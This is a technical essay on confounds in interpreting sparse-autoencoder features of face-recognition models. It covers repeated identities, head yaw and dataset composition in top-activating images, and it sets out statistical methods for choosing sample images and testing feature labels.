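# Nuisance confounds in feature interpretation: repeated identities, head yaw and other incidental patterns in top-activating images

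## What a feature's strongest images show and why they can mislead

Feature interpretation is the attempt to work out what some part of a neural network's internal activity represents. For image models, researchers usually collect the images that produce the strongest response in that part and look for what they have in common. This method is quick and needs no annotated data, but the strongest images often share several things, and the most noticeable one may have little to do with the response.

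Suppose a researcher studying a face-recognition model looks at the hundred images that activate one feature most strongly. Everyone in them wears sunglasses. Sixty of the images show the same three people, twenty images each, and the other forty each show someone different. In most of the hundred, the head is turned well to one side. The feature may therefore respond to sunglasses, to those three faces, or to turned heads, although "sunglasses" looks like the obvious label. This example is invented and will come up again.

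### Features, activations and the grid

A *feature* is a single neuron, a unit of a sparse autoencoder (explained below) or a direction in a model's internal activity that someone wants to interpret. Its *activation* on an image is a number measuring how strongly it responds. In face recognition, the activity of most interest is the *template*, the vector, typically with 512 entries, that the model uses to represent a face. A system decides whether two photographs show the same person by comparing their templates.

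Single neurons are hard to read. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) give the usual account of why in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*: a network represents more properties than it has neurons, so the properties share overlapping directions (*superposition*), and one neuron then responds in several unrelated contexts (*polysemanticity*). A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a separate network meant to undo the overlap. It rewrites the activity as a large set of features, few of them active for any one image, and it learns to do so by rebuilding the original activity from those few. In the version that Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) use in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, the encoder fits on one line:

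f(x) = max(0, W(x − b) + c)

Here x is the model's activity for an image or a patch of one, W is a learned matrix with one row per feature, and b and c are learned offsets. Each activation is a weighted sum of the entries of x, plus a constant, with negative results set to zero. SAEs vary a good deal in size. *FaceMINT* (Rot, Jutreša and colleagues, 2025) expands 512-entry face templates into 65,536 features, of which about 200 to 940 are active for a typical face, depending on the model and the type of SAE. *SCOUT* (Todorov, Rot and colleagues, 2026) uses 8,192 features, of which 32 are active on average.

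SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction and sparsity, not agreement with human concepts. Chiaburu and colleagues found that common SAE scores don't correlate with one another or with a test of how well a written description predicts a feature's activations. An SAE unit may be easier to label than a raw neuron, but a good score on one of these measures doesn't guarantee that the unit has a clear meaning.

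To get the grid, a researcher runs every image in a dataset through the model and the SAE, records the feature's activation on each, and keeps the few dozen or few hundred images with the highest activations. These are the *top-activating images*. Rot and colleagues did this with Glint360K, a collection of about 17 million face images, and looked at up to 256 images for each feature they inspected, or about one image in 66,000.

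Such a ranking can expose a bad label, but using it to confirm a label is harder. Stevens and colleagues searched for a "Brazil" feature in DINOv2, an image model trained without text, and found one that fired on the pictures of Brazil they had chosen. When they ranked ImageNet, a large general collection of photographs, by the same feature, the top images were of lamps, and they concluded that the feature did not reliably detect Brazilian symbols.

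### Why the top of a ranking is not a random sample

Two images that lie close together in the model's internal space get similar activations on every feature, whatever it encodes. If the images have activity x and x′, and a feature's row in W is w, their activations before the cut at zero differ by w·(x − x′), which is at most the length of w times the distance between x and x′.

Face-recognition models place photographs of the same person close together. Hill, Parde and colleagues (2018) showed this in *Deep Convolutional Neural Networks in the Face of Caricature*, using 1,400 renderings of 140 laser-scanned heads, each from five viewpoints and under two kinds of lighting. The images clustered by person, then by lighting within each person, and lined up by viewpoint within each lighting condition. A linear read-out recovered yaw, the left-right rotation of the head, to within about 6 degrees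 on average. A photograph's nearest neighbours are therefore likely to show the same person in the same light and at a similar angle, and if one of these images ranks at the top for a feature, the others probably rank high too.

Datasets gathered from the web make this worse, because many pictures of a well-known person come from the same event or are copies of one photograph. Schlett, Rathgeb and colleagues (2024), in *Double Trouble?*, searched five face datasets for exact and near duplicates. Of the 6.46 million images in C-MS-Celeb, 753,277 were exact or near duplicates of another image of the same person, and about four in five people had at least one set of duplicates. The much smaller LFW dataset had six such images, so how much repetition to expect depends heavily on the dataset.

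The effect of repeated identities can be roughly estimated from *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), which recorded the responses of 512 units to 22,357 images of 3,531 people. On average, the identity of the person pictured accounted for 69.1% of the variance in a unit's response. With only about six pictures per person, chance alone would give about 16%. The excess implies a correlation of roughly 0.6 between a typical unit's responses to two pictures of the same person.

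Statisticians face the same problem when they survey patients from a few clinics or pupils from a few classrooms. The guide *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research* gives the standard correction, the design effect, as 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of members in a cluster and ICC, the intracluster correlation, measures how alike they are. Dividing the number of observations by the design effect gives the equivalent number of independent observations. For the sixty pictures of three people, with m = 20 and an ICC of 0.6, the design effect is 12.4, so the sixty pictures are equivalent to about five independent ones. If the pictures of each person were identical, the ICC would be 1 and the sixty would be equivalent to three, one per person. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* describes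 the same limit for patients, where measuring a second member of a cluster adds no information if all its members are identical.

So the forty strangers fill less than half of the grid but provide most of its evidence. The figure of 0.6 comes from ordinary units in one network, and an SAE feature may depend on identity much more or much less. Rot and colleagues counted between 41 and 246 different people in a feature's top 256 images.

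Ranking also magnifies weak influences. A feature might respond to sunglasses but activate half a standard deviation more strongly when the head is turned. If half of the sunglasses pictures in the dataset show turned heads, and activations otherwise follow a bell curve, head angle explains only about 6% of the variance over all of those pictures. Among the top one in a thousand, however, about 85% have turned heads. The label "sunglasses" would be correct, but the grid would look like a collection of turned heads. Most features may be less sensitive to pose than that. In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, viewpoint explained 0.2% of a unit's variance on average, which by the same arithmetic would raise the share of turned heads from 50% to only about 57%. Rot and colleagues found no significant difference in yaw between the strongest and weakest images of the features they had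 labelled.

A label can fit all of a feature's strongest images and still miss most of what the feature does. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that the highest range of activations accounts for a very small percentage of a neuron's causal effect, and that the inputs behind lower activations are often very different. *CLIP-Dissect* (2022), which introduced a method for describing neurons automatically, reports a similar result for image models. Its descriptions matched the top 0.1% of images quite well, but images from the top 1% and 5% showed concepts only slightly related to the description. Part of the reason may be that the dataset held few images of each higher-level concept, so the ranking soon ran out of them.

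### What a shared pattern can mean

A *nuisance variable* is a property of the images other than the concept under test. It becomes a *confound* when it varies together with the concept, so that either could explain the activations. Suppose the three people in the grid wear sunglasses in every picture the dataset has of them. Identity is then a confound. If they wear sunglasses in only half of their pictures, and only those pictures reached the grid, identity is a much less likely explanation. Telling these cases apart requires checking the images outside the grid. A property that every image in the dataset shares cannot be a confound, because it does not vary. Rot and colleagues aligned all their faces and reduced them to the same size, so neither alignment nor size can explain why one image outranks another.

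Which variable is a nuisance depends on the question. Yaw is a nuisance when testing the label "sunglasses", but it is the concept when testing "head turned to the left", and sunglasses are then the nuisance. The same is true of identity. Rot and colleagues wanted features that generalise, so they rejected features that only a single person's images activate. A study of which people a model has memorised would look for those same features.

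The simplest explanation of the grid is that the feature encodes sunglasses. If so, it should respond to sunglasses on people who weren't in the ranked images, whichever way they face, and stop responding when the sunglasses are removed.

The feature may instead encode the nuisance variable, as the single-person features in *FaceMINT* do. If the person one of them encodes always wore sunglasses, all of its top images would show sunglasses. In the invented example, the forty strangers are evidence against the feature encoding three particular faces, but it could still encode turned heads.

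A feature may also encode a combination of properties. Parde and colleagues found that identity, gender and viewpoint all contributed to every unit they examined. Some labels in *FaceMINT*, such as "bald white men" and "young male Asians", are combinations. In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) traced which patches of an image cause a feature to fire, and found that these often differ from the patches where its activation is highest. One feature that might have passed for "open mouth" also needed eyes and a nose, and they describe it as a "roaring face" feature. If a feature encodes a combination, any one of the properties alone should produce a weak response or none.

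A polysemantic feature could respond to sunglasses and, separately, to something unrelated. Images of the unrelated thing may rank lower or be missing from this dataset. Tests on sunglasses alone would all support the sunglasses interpretation, and the other response would show up only in images from further down the ranking or from another dataset.

The last possibility is that the pattern comes from the composition of the dataset. In the best-known demonstration, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) asked two annotators whether the ten sentences that most strongly activated a neuron in the language model BERT shared a pattern. Both annotators found one 80% of the time for 25 neurons, 82% of the time for 33 random directions in the model's internal space, which nobody had reason to think meaningful, and 14% of the time for random sets of ten sentences.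 The patterns also changed with the source of the sentences. One neuron's top sentences were questions about the meaning of songs in one dataset and statements about dated historical events in another. Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute these results to datasets that each cover a narrow region of the model's space and to the tendency of neighbours in that space to resemble each other, though they also allow for some annotator error. The resemblance between neighbours also brings photographs of one person together in a ranking.

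The labels given to neurons in image models also depend on the dataset, because a labeller can only find what the dataset contains. *Overlooked factors in concept-based explanations* (2022) labelled the same neurons using two annotated image collections, ADE20k and Pascal. One neuron was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "airplane" with Pascal. The score behind these labels measures how much the neuron's response overlaps with the labelled object, from 0 to 1. "Pool table" scored 0.135 on ADE20k and 0.002 on Pascal, while "airplane" scored zero on ADE20k and 0.079 on Pascal.

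For the sunglasses grid, the explanations lead to different expectations about new images:

| What lies behind the pattern | Stranger in sunglasses, facing the camera | One of the three people, head turned, no sunglasses | Top-activating images from another dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunglasses | Strong response | Little or none | Sunglasses, on other people |
| The three faces, or turned heads | Little or none | Strong response | The same people if present, or turned heads, with and without sunglasses |
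| Sunglasses combined with identity or pose | Weak or none | Weak or none | Mostly images with both ingredients |
| Sunglasses and something unrelated | Strong response | Little or none | Sunglasses, the unrelated thing, or a mixture |
| Composition of the dataset | No consistent response | No consistent response | Probably a different pattern |

All five rows are compatible with a hundred pictures of people in sunglasses, although the forty strangers make some rows less likely than others. The grid gives the share of sunglasses among strong images. A label, conversely, describes how the feature responds when sunglasses are present and when they are absent. If the dataset holds fifty thousand pictures of people in sunglasses, the grid leaves out 49,900 of them, and it includes no pictures of people without sunglasses.

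## Choosing the images and proposing a label

What a grid can show depends on the dataset, the number of images, the part of the activation range they come from, and the weakly activating or inactive images placed beside them. A common shortcut is to show only the strongest images from one dataset. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) did this in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, using image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They gave GPT-5.5, a model that accepts both images and text, the 25 strongest images for each feature and asked for one sentence on what the feature responds to. The prompt included no inactive images and did not offer "several things" or "no clear pattern" as possible answers. Given that prompt and the hundred pictures from the invented example, both a model and most people would probably answer "people wearing sunglasses".

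### The dataset

A dataset has to contain enough images that activate the feature. If a feature is active on one face in 10,000, about 1,700 of the 17 million images in Glint360K would activate it. *Automatic Interpretation of Visual Concepts* (Meissen, Bouzid and colleagues, 2026) compared labelling methods on SynthFace, a collection of 95,801 computer-generated faces. About ten of those would activate the feature, which is too few to choose images from across a range of activations.

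Small datasets can also be better documented. The software that rendered SynthFace recorded each face's glasses, hair colour, lighting and other attributes, so a researcher can check which attributes occur together without annotating the images. Web collections rarely include such records.

Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend testing any interpretation on several datasets. The sentences that most strongly activated one BERT neuron were about songs in one dataset and dated events in another, and a collection of books suggested a third meaning. For faces, the second dataset should contain different people and come from different sources, because two collections of celebrity photographs may include the same celebrities and sometimes the same photographs.

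The images used to test a label should also be separate from those used to write it, as *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) advises. For faces, splitting by person is safer than splitting by image. If the three people from the sunglasses grid appear in both halves, a label that describes those people rather than the feature will pass the test.

### How FaceMINT selected and inspected features

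Rot and colleagues trained several types of SAE on templates from two face-recognition models, AdaFace and SwinFace. Each SAE had 65,536 features, too many to inspect, so they sampled 200 per SAE from the features that were active on between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000 of the Glint360K images. Rarer features usually had too few images to interpret, apart from the single-person features that the study excluded. For features active on more than a tenth of the dataset, even the images that activated them most strongly contained many distractors, and the overwhelming majority of the features inspected showed no discernible pattern.

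For each sampled feature, two examiners independently looked at up to 256 of the images that activated it most strongly and tried to name something that most of them shared. The feature counted as interpretable only if both examiners gave the same interpretation. The examiners also looked at an artificial image optimised to activate the feature, which ideally would show the same thing.

The share of a feature's activity that the 256 images cover depends on how often the feature is active. Features at the lower end of the frequency band are active on about 170 images, all of which the examiners saw, while those at the upper end are active on about 17,000, of which the examiners saw the top 1.5%. A label for a feature at the upper end is weak evidence of what the feature responds to in the other 98.5%.

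Rot and colleagues conclude that relatively few features had a readily apparent interpretation. They present sixteen examples, eight from each model:

- **AdaFace:** infants; caricatures and comics; overweight; older men with beards; baseball caps; young male Asians; bindi; bald white men.
- **SwinFace:** squinting; eyeglasses; dark hair and background; Arab headdress; nasolabial folds (the creases from nose to mouth); large forehead; mouth obstructed; red cheeks.

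These are selected examples, so they don't give a success rate. Meissen and colleagues provide a rough comparison. They automatically labelled all 512 features of an SAE for SynthFace, and about a third of the labels scored above 0.75 with ordinary inactive images for contrast, on a scale where guessing gives 0.5.

To check the FaceMINT labels, Rot and colleagues asked 89 people, nine of them biometrics experts, to describe in their own words what the strongest images had in common. At least 88% of respondents gave a matching description for seven of the eleven features reported, including "infants", "bindi" and "mouth obstructed". The match rate was 60% for "overweight", 25% for "squinting", 19% for "red cheeks" and 17% for "large forehead". Two examiners had agreed on all these labels, so agreement between two people who work together is fairly weak evidence that a pattern is obvious to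 others.

Even 98% agreement shows only how visible a pattern is in the strongest images, because the respondents saw the same kind of grid as the examiners. If every image in the grid shows sunglasses and a turned head, a thousand people may agree on "sunglasses" while the feature responds to the turned head.

### Scoring a label on new images

To find out which choice of images gives better labels, Meissen and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write a label from example images. They then gave the model the label and up to 200 held-out images, half of which activated the feature, and asked it to decide whether the label applied to each one. If the label is good, these answers should agree with the feature's activity. Precision is the share of the images marked by the model that really activate the feature. Recall is the share of the activating images that the model marked. The main score, F1, combines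 them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

They averaged the score over all the features of an SAE for each of three datasets: SynthFace, Hancock (microscope images of head and neck tumours) and BigEarthNet (satellite images from ten European countries). Repeated runs showed that differences smaller than 0.6 percentage points on SynthFace, 0.9 on Hancock and 0.5 on BigEarthNet could be noise.

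### How many images

With one example image, the labels for SynthFace scored 48.2%, no better than guessing, and with 24 they scored 60.9%. The gains on the other datasets were smaller, from 64.3% to 68.1% on Hancock and from 63.4% to 69.7% on BigEarthNet. Most of the improvement came with the first eight images, which brought the scores to 59.3% on SynthFace, 67.9% on Hancock and 68.7% on BigEarthNet.

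The arrangement of the images mattered more than increasing their number from eight to 24. On SynthFace, using one grid of active images and one of inactive images was 3.8 points better than showing the images separately. On the other two datasets, separate images were better by 1.7 points. Meissen and colleagues suggest that grids help with aligned faces because each part of the face is in the same place in every image.

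These numbers concern how many images a model needs to write a label. Checking whether a few people or one head angle dominate the selection takes more images, since eight images can easily show eight different people by chance.

### Which part of the activation range

Meissen and colleagues also varied how strongly the example images activated the feature. They took all the images that activated it, drew examples at random from those above a given percentile of activation, and compared this with taking the most strongly activating images.

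| Images used to write the label | SynthFace | Hancock | BigEarthNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, above the 10th percentile | 59.3% | 68.8% | 70.8% |
| Random, above the 40th | 61.2% | 69.9% | 70.8% |
| Random, above the 50th | 62.0% | 69.5% | 71.2% |
| Random, above the 80th | 65.0% | 68.3% | 69.7% |
| Random, above the 90th | 64.9% | 68.3% | 67.9% |
| Most extreme | 64.1% | 63.6% | 65.0% |

On the synthetic faces, images with stronger activations gave better labels across almost the whole range. On the two natural datasets, the best activation limit was near the middle, and using the most extreme images lowered scores by more than six points. Much of that loss occurred within the top tenth. Labels from random images in the top tenth scored higher than labels from the most extreme ones, by 4.7 points on Hancock and 2.9 on BigEarthNet.

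Meissen and colleagues give two reasons. The first is that the strongest images in natural data are often outliers. Their example is a feature for hypochromasia, which means that tissue has taken up little stain. Such a feature may respond most strongly to an empty slide, which has no tissue to stain. Someone who saw only those slides might reasonably label the feature "blank background". The second reason is that the strongest images are less diverse, which makes it harder to tell the pattern the feature responds to from others the images happen to share. SynthFace has few outliers because its images are rendered under controlled conditions.

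An earlier method, which takes the top-activating images and keeps the ones most similar to one another, scored about the same as taking the extremes. It would also be risky in a face dataset, because the most similar images are likely to be several pictures of one person.

It isn't clear which column of the table best predicts the result for photographs of real faces. Aligned photographs resemble SynthFace in layout, but web collections also contain drawings, blurred pictures, wrong detections and duplicates, which can rank at the top just as empty slides can. I expect the middle and upper parts of the range to be safer than the extreme top, but nobody in these studies tested that on real faces.

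### Which inactive images to set beside them

Inactive images show what the feature doesn't respond to. When Meissen and colleagues added randomly chosen inactive images to the examples, the score rose by 3.9 points on SynthFace and 2.3 on BigEarthNet. The 0.6-point rise on Hancock was within the noise. With Qwen3-VL, a smaller labelling model, the SynthFace score rose much more, from 52.9% to 66.9%.

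They expected close matches to work better still, but these lowered the score on every dataset, by 2.3 to 5.6 points compared with using no inactive images. To find each match, they computed what an active image's internal representation would be if the feature were inactive, then took the real image nearest to that. Their explanation is that real pairs differing only in the concept are rare, so the nearest image usually differs in other ways too. Generated pairs helped on SynthFace, but not on the natural datasets.

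Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, found a larger benefit from weakly activating images in a harder test. They chose pairs of images that a vision model represents as similar but that activate a feature very differently, and asked GPT-5.6-Terra which image activates it more, so guessing gives 50% accuracy. For bird photographs and the vision model DINOv3, accuracy was 62.8% with a text label written from the strongest images, 66.3% with the strongest images themselves, and 73.0% with weakly activating images added to them. The gain from the weak images ranged from 1.7 to 6.9 percentage points across four datasets and two vision models, and was smallest on ImageNet, where the categories are easiest to tell apart.

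So random inactive images are better for proposing a label, and similar ones are useful for testing it. Weakly activating images can also show whether every part of a label is necessary. For the label "older men, beards", Rot and colleagues compared the 256 strongest images with 256 of the weakest. The weak set included older men without beards and younger men with beards, but no older men with beards. This pattern fits a feature that responds to the combination better than one that responds to either property alone.

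### How a wrong label can score well

An automatic labeller works from the same images as a human one, so it is subject to the same confounds. Meissen and colleagues saw this directly with 14 SynthFace attributes whose correct names they knew. They trained a probe, a simple classifier on the model's internal activity, for each attribute and had GPT-4.1 label the probe's direction. The labels for "eyeglasses" and "beard" stayed nearly the same. But "blonde hair" became "Light blonde hair and pale pigmentation", "grey hair" gained "signs of aging", and "dark hair" became "Visible natural hair (no head coverings)". Some of the drift may come from the probes, which don't follow the attributes perfectly. The generated labels still averaged 85.2%, only three points below the correct names.

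An appendix to the same study explains how this can happen. Let φ be the F1 score that the correct label would get. Let c be the overlap between the correct concept and a wrong one, meaning the share of images with either concept that also have the other. If the feature's errors are unrelated to the overlap, the wrong label scores about

F1 ≈ c × φ

Suppose a test set has 100 pictures with sunglasses and 100 with turned heads, and 80 pictures have both, so c is 0.8. The feature is active on 100 pictures, 90 of them with sunglasses, so the label "sunglasses" scores 0.90. About 80% of those 90 pictures, or 72, also show a turned head, so the label "turned head" scores about 0.72, or slightly more if any of the other ten active pictures show turned heads. That is higher than the average label's score in the SynthFace experiments. A correct label for a less consistent feature could also score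 0.72. Telling the two cases apart requires the 20 pictures with sunglasses and no turned head, and the 20 with a turned head and no sunglasses.

A label can also score well because it is too broad. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that responds to pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. If a researcher checks only the three pictures that activate the neuron, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because this check measures only recall, which is always perfect for a broad enough label. F1 is lower for "animal" because the label also fits the three pictures that don't activate the neuron. Of the 18 measures they examined, F1 was one of five that passed two basic tests of whether the score changes when many of the concept's labels are wrong. Testing on a mixture of top and random images did not pass both.

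Even F1 can overstate how well a label fits when half the test images are active, because most features are active on a much smaller share of images. Suppose a sunglasses feature is active on 1% of a dataset, and the label "eyewear" fits all of those images and 10% of the rest. In a test set of 100 active and 100 inactive images, the label wrongly fits ten images and its F1 is 0.95. In 10,000 images at their natural frequency, it wrongly fits 990 and its F1 is 0.17. A balanced test set needs fewer images, but the score is only reliable if the errors on inactive images are scaled up to their natural frequency.

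In Chiaburu and colleagues' mixed test, a language model writes a label from captions of five of a feature's ten strongest images, then uses the label to predict activations on the other five and on five random images. The model's scores correlated with human participants' scores at 0.62, but the comparison covered only 14 images, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. If the ten strongest images include several pictures of one person, that person may appear both in the images used to write the label and in those used to test it. Naming something the person always wears will then help the label pass, even if the feature doesn't respond to it.

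Todorov and colleagues start from a concept and search for matching features. They use CLIP, a model that scores how well an image fits a text, to collect 1,024 images that fit descriptions such as "bald person" and 1,024 that don't. For each feature, they calculate the share of each group that activates it and subtract the second share from the first. Of the ten features with the largest differences, they keep those for which CLIP finds the concept in at least 80% of the 10,000 strongest images, with one image per person. This second check covers much more of the ranking than a grid of 256 images and prevents a few people from dominating. But most bald people in a face dataset are probably men, so a feature for bald men would pass both checks under the label "bald".

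A feature can also score highly for a concept the researcher doesn't care about. In the Hancock images, Meissen and colleagues found a feature labelled "Blurred tissue architecture" that scored 0.95, the same as one labelled "High nuclear density". The first label may be accurate, but it describes the photography rather than the tumour, and they classify the feature as an artefact of the dataset.

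### A first draw

A reasonable first selection has three parts totalling 220 images, fewer than the 256 in a FaceMINT grid. The sizes below are a judgement based on these results.

1. Take the 24 strongest images exactly as they rank, including repeats. They show outliers, duplicates and any person who dominates the top.
2. Divide the remaining active images into four equal groups by activation, and draw 24 at random from each, using no person twice. Record how many active images there are in total, since 24 may be most of a group or a tiny part of it.
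3. Draw 100 inactive images at random from the same dataset.

A random sample of 24 images is enough to reveal common exceptions to the label but not rare ones. If all 24 fit, up to about 12% of the images they were drawn from could still be exceptions, at the 95% confidence level. With a sample of 60, the figure falls to about 5%. This calculation doesn't work for the 24 strongest images, because they aren't a random sample.

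The label should come from comparing the two stronger random groups with the inactive images. The top 24 and the two weaker groups then serve as a check on it. The person or model writing the label should list every property that is more common among the active images, instead of choosing one. For the sunglasses feature, the list would start with "sunglasses", "head turned to the side" and the names of the three people. If the weaker groups contain many strangers in sunglasses who face the camera, the head turn and the three identities become less likely explanations. If they contain turned heads without sunglasses, "sunglasses" becomes doubtful, even if the top-ranked images strongly supported it.

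## Counting how often each person appears

Once three people are on the list of possible explanations for a feature, the next step is to count how often they, and everyone else, appear among the top-activating images. This requires an identity for every image. Four numbers then describe the set:

1. The number of distinct people.
2. The largest share, which is the fraction of the images that show the most frequent person.
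3. The effective number of identities, which is low when a few people dominate.
4. The fraction of each leading person's images in the dataset that reached the top set.

The effective number is one divided by the sum of the squared shares:

effective number = 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …)

Here p₁ is the first person's share of the images, p₂ the second person's, and so on. If 20 people appear equally often, the effective number is 20.

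Another invented sunglasses feature has less repetition than the first. The dataset contains 10,000 people with 20 images each. Of the 100 strongest images, 18 show one person, 14 show a second, 8 show a third, and the other 60 each show someone different. That makes 63 distinct people, with a largest share of 18%. The squared shares add up to 0.0644, so the effective number is 1/0.0644, or about 15.5. The first feature, with three people appearing twenty times each and forty people once, has an effective number of about 8. The effective number measures how concentrated the set is rather than how much evidence it holds, since the 60 people who appear once still provide 60 independent images.

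The top set contains 90% of the first person's images, 70% of the second's and 40% of the third's, compared with 0.05% of the dataset. These fractions matter most when some people have far more images than others, because someone with thousands of images may appear often by chance. The images missing from the top set are also worth checking. If the first person wears sunglasses in every image except the two missing ones, the feature probably activates strongly on that person only when they wear sunglasses.

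### Choosing a baseline

Whether an effective number of 15.5 is low depends on how much repetition to expect in a random draw from the whole dataset. This is easiest to calculate by counting same-person pairs, meaning any two images in the set that show the same person. In the top images, the three most frequent people contribute 153, 91 and 28 pairs, or 272 of the 4,950 possible pairs. In a random draw, the chance that a second image shows the same person as the first is 19 in 199,999. The expected number of same-person pairs is therefore 4,950 × 19/199,999, or about 0.47, and the top images contain almost 600 times that many.

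A feature can exceed that baseline without responding to identity, because some concepts are stable within a person. Suppose 200 of the 10,000 people are bald in all their images, and a feature responds only to baldness. A random 100 of these 4,000 images would contain about 24 same-person pairs, fifty times the figure for the whole dataset. A feature for one sex would only double the whole-dataset figure, to 0.94, since it leaves about 5,000 people to draw from. A feature for closed eyes would leave it at 0.47 if everyone has closed eyes in about one picture in fifty.

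A fairer baseline draws only from images that show the proposed concept. Suppose 4,000 images show sunglasses, and they come from 400 people. With ten images each, the expected number of pairs is 4,950 × 9/3,999, or about 11. The real counts must be less even than that, because one person already has 18 sunglasses images in the top set. For uneven counts, the formula is

expected pairs = n(n − 1)/2 × Σ mᵢ(mᵢ − 1) / (M(M − 1))

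where n is the number of top images, mᵢ is the number of concept images of person i, and M is the total number of concept images. Even the most uneven split possible here, with between 1 and 20 sunglasses images per person, gives only about 22 pairs. The presence of sunglasses therefore doesn't explain the 272.

The enrichment also depends on the baseline. The first person supplies 18% of the top set but 0.01% of the dataset, an enrichment of 1,800. If that person wears sunglasses in all 20 of their images, they supply 0.5% of the sunglasses images, and the enrichment measured against those images is only 36.

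An excess over the second baseline still doesn't prove that the feature responds to identity, because concepts come in degrees. If a feature measured baldness perfectly, and each person were equally bald in every photograph, the top 100 would consist of the five baldest people with 20 images each. Those images would form 950 same-person pairs, even though "baldness" is the correct label for the feature. For such concepts, a better comparison is the 100 images that human raters, or a separate classifier, consider the strongest examples. For sunglasses, the degree might be how dark or large the lenses are.

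A third baseline accounts for the model's tendency to rank photographs of one person together, whatever a feature encodes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends applying the same interpretation method to randomised versions of a model and comparing the results. Here, a researcher could rank the images along several hundred random directions in the template space and count the same-person pairs in each top 100. If random directions often produce 272 pairs, the feature is no more tied to particular people than an arbitrary direction, although its grid still contains few independent examples.

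*PhysSAE* (2026) describes a similar problem in SAEs trained on networks that solve physics equations. Shuffling a concept's values across positions destroys their smoothness, so every smooth concept in the study easily passed a test against shuffled values. The study instead required a result to exceed the 95th percentile of results from untrained networks and networks trained on other equations. Drawing faces from the whole dataset has the same weakness as shuffling, because it ignores the many properties that photographs of one person share.

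### Testing one feature or thousands

A permutation test estimates how often chance alone would produce as many pairs as the feature did. For the sunglasses baseline:

1. Draw 100 of the 4,000 sunglasses images at random, without replacement, keeping their identity labels.
2. Count the same-person pairs.
3. Repeat this m times, and let b be the number of draws with at least 272 pairs.
4. Calculate p = (b + 1)/(m + 1).

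The draws come from the real images, so they account for some people having more sunglasses pictures than others. None of the 9,999 draws reached 272, so p is 0.0001.

Phipson and Smyth (2010) explain in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* that without the added ones, the estimate b/m understates the p-value and can be exactly zero, which no finite number of random draws can justify. In their example, 30,000 genes are tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene has any effect, about 30 will get a p-value of zero and remain significant after any correction for multiple tests.

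An SAE raises the same difficulty. If someone tests 8,192 features at a threshold of 0.05, about 410 will appear to repeat people too often even if none really does. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the expected share of false results among the features it flags. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p₍ₖ₎ ≤ (k/D) × q

where p₍ₖ₎ is the k-th smallest p-value, D is the number of features tested and q is the acceptable share of false results, often 0.05. It then flags the k features with the smallest p-values. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) combines this procedure with the add-one formula to compare the internal representations of different models.

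The stricter Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests. *Wavelet Scattering Transform for Interpretable Schizophrenia Biomarker Discovery and Classification* (2026) used Benjamini-Hochberg for its main results and Bonferroni to pick out the strongest among about 5,600 measurements of brain activity. For 8,192 features, Bonferroni requires at least 163,839 draws per feature, since fewer can't produce a small enough p-value. With Benjamini-Hochberg, 9,999 draws are enough if at least 17 features reach the minimum p-value of 0.0001. The whole-dataset baseline takes less computation, because one set of draws can be used for every feature with the same number of top images.

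The same problem arises when researchers search an SAE for features related to a concept. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, tested the 512 most active features of a language-model SAE for a link to positive or negative sentiment. The method creates an artificial copy of each feature that has the same correlations with the other features but no connection of its own with sentiment, then keeps only the features that predict sentiment clearly better than their copies. At a false discovery rate of 10%, 129 features passed. Enkhbayar concludes that the other 75% carry no relevant signal, but some may carry a signal too weak for the test to detect.

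A p-value can be small even when identity has little effect, so the counts should accompany it. In the network that Parde and colleagues studied, all 512 units distinguished between people after a Bonferroni correction. More than half also distinguished between viewpoints, even though viewpoint had only a tiny effect on their responses.

### Repetition in published studies

Researchers found neurons selective for particular people long before they used SAEs on faces. Sun, Wang and Tang (2014), in *Deeply learned face representations are sparse, selective, and robust*, examined 512 neurons near the output of DeepID2+, a face-recognition network. A typical neuron was active on about half of all face images. For any given person, however, some neurons were active on almost every image and others on almost none. For some people the network had not seen in training, the best single neuron could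 separate their images from everyone else's with about 97% accuracy.

Such a neuron is still far from detecting only one person. The 97% gives equal weight to the person's images and everyone else's. If the neuron wrongly accepts 3% of other people's images, it would accept about 6,000 of them in the invented dataset, and at most 20 images of the right person.

Sun and colleagues also found strong selectivity for sex, baldness and grey hair, and weaker selectivity for attributes such as blond hair that can change between one person's photographs, as expected of a network trained to tell people apart. The concepts a face model represents most clearly are therefore often ones where the same people naturally recur across the matching images, which makes the concept-based baseline especially important.

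The single-person SAE features that Rot and colleagues excluded came mainly from the rarest cluster, whose features were each active on about 10 to 100 images. Glint360K has a similar number of images per person, averaging about 47 across its 360,000 people, according to *Masked Face Recognition Challenge* (2021).

This exclusion removes only the extreme cases. A feature can survive it even if one person supplies a large part of the top set, as six of the published features show:

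| Feature | Distinct people in the top 256 images | Images of the most frequent person | Effective number of identities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald white men | 246 | 3 | 229–236 |
| Infants | 122 | 8 | 50–113 |
| Baseball caps | 108 | 61 | 8–16 |
| Older men, beards | 65 | 77 | 5–10 |
| Bindi | 41 | 92 | 4–7 |
| Dark hair and background | 71 | 106 | 4–6 |

Rot and colleagues report the first two counts. The last column gives the range of effective numbers consistent with these counts. "Dark hair and background" has more distinct people than "bindi" but about the same effective number, because one person appears in 41% of its images.

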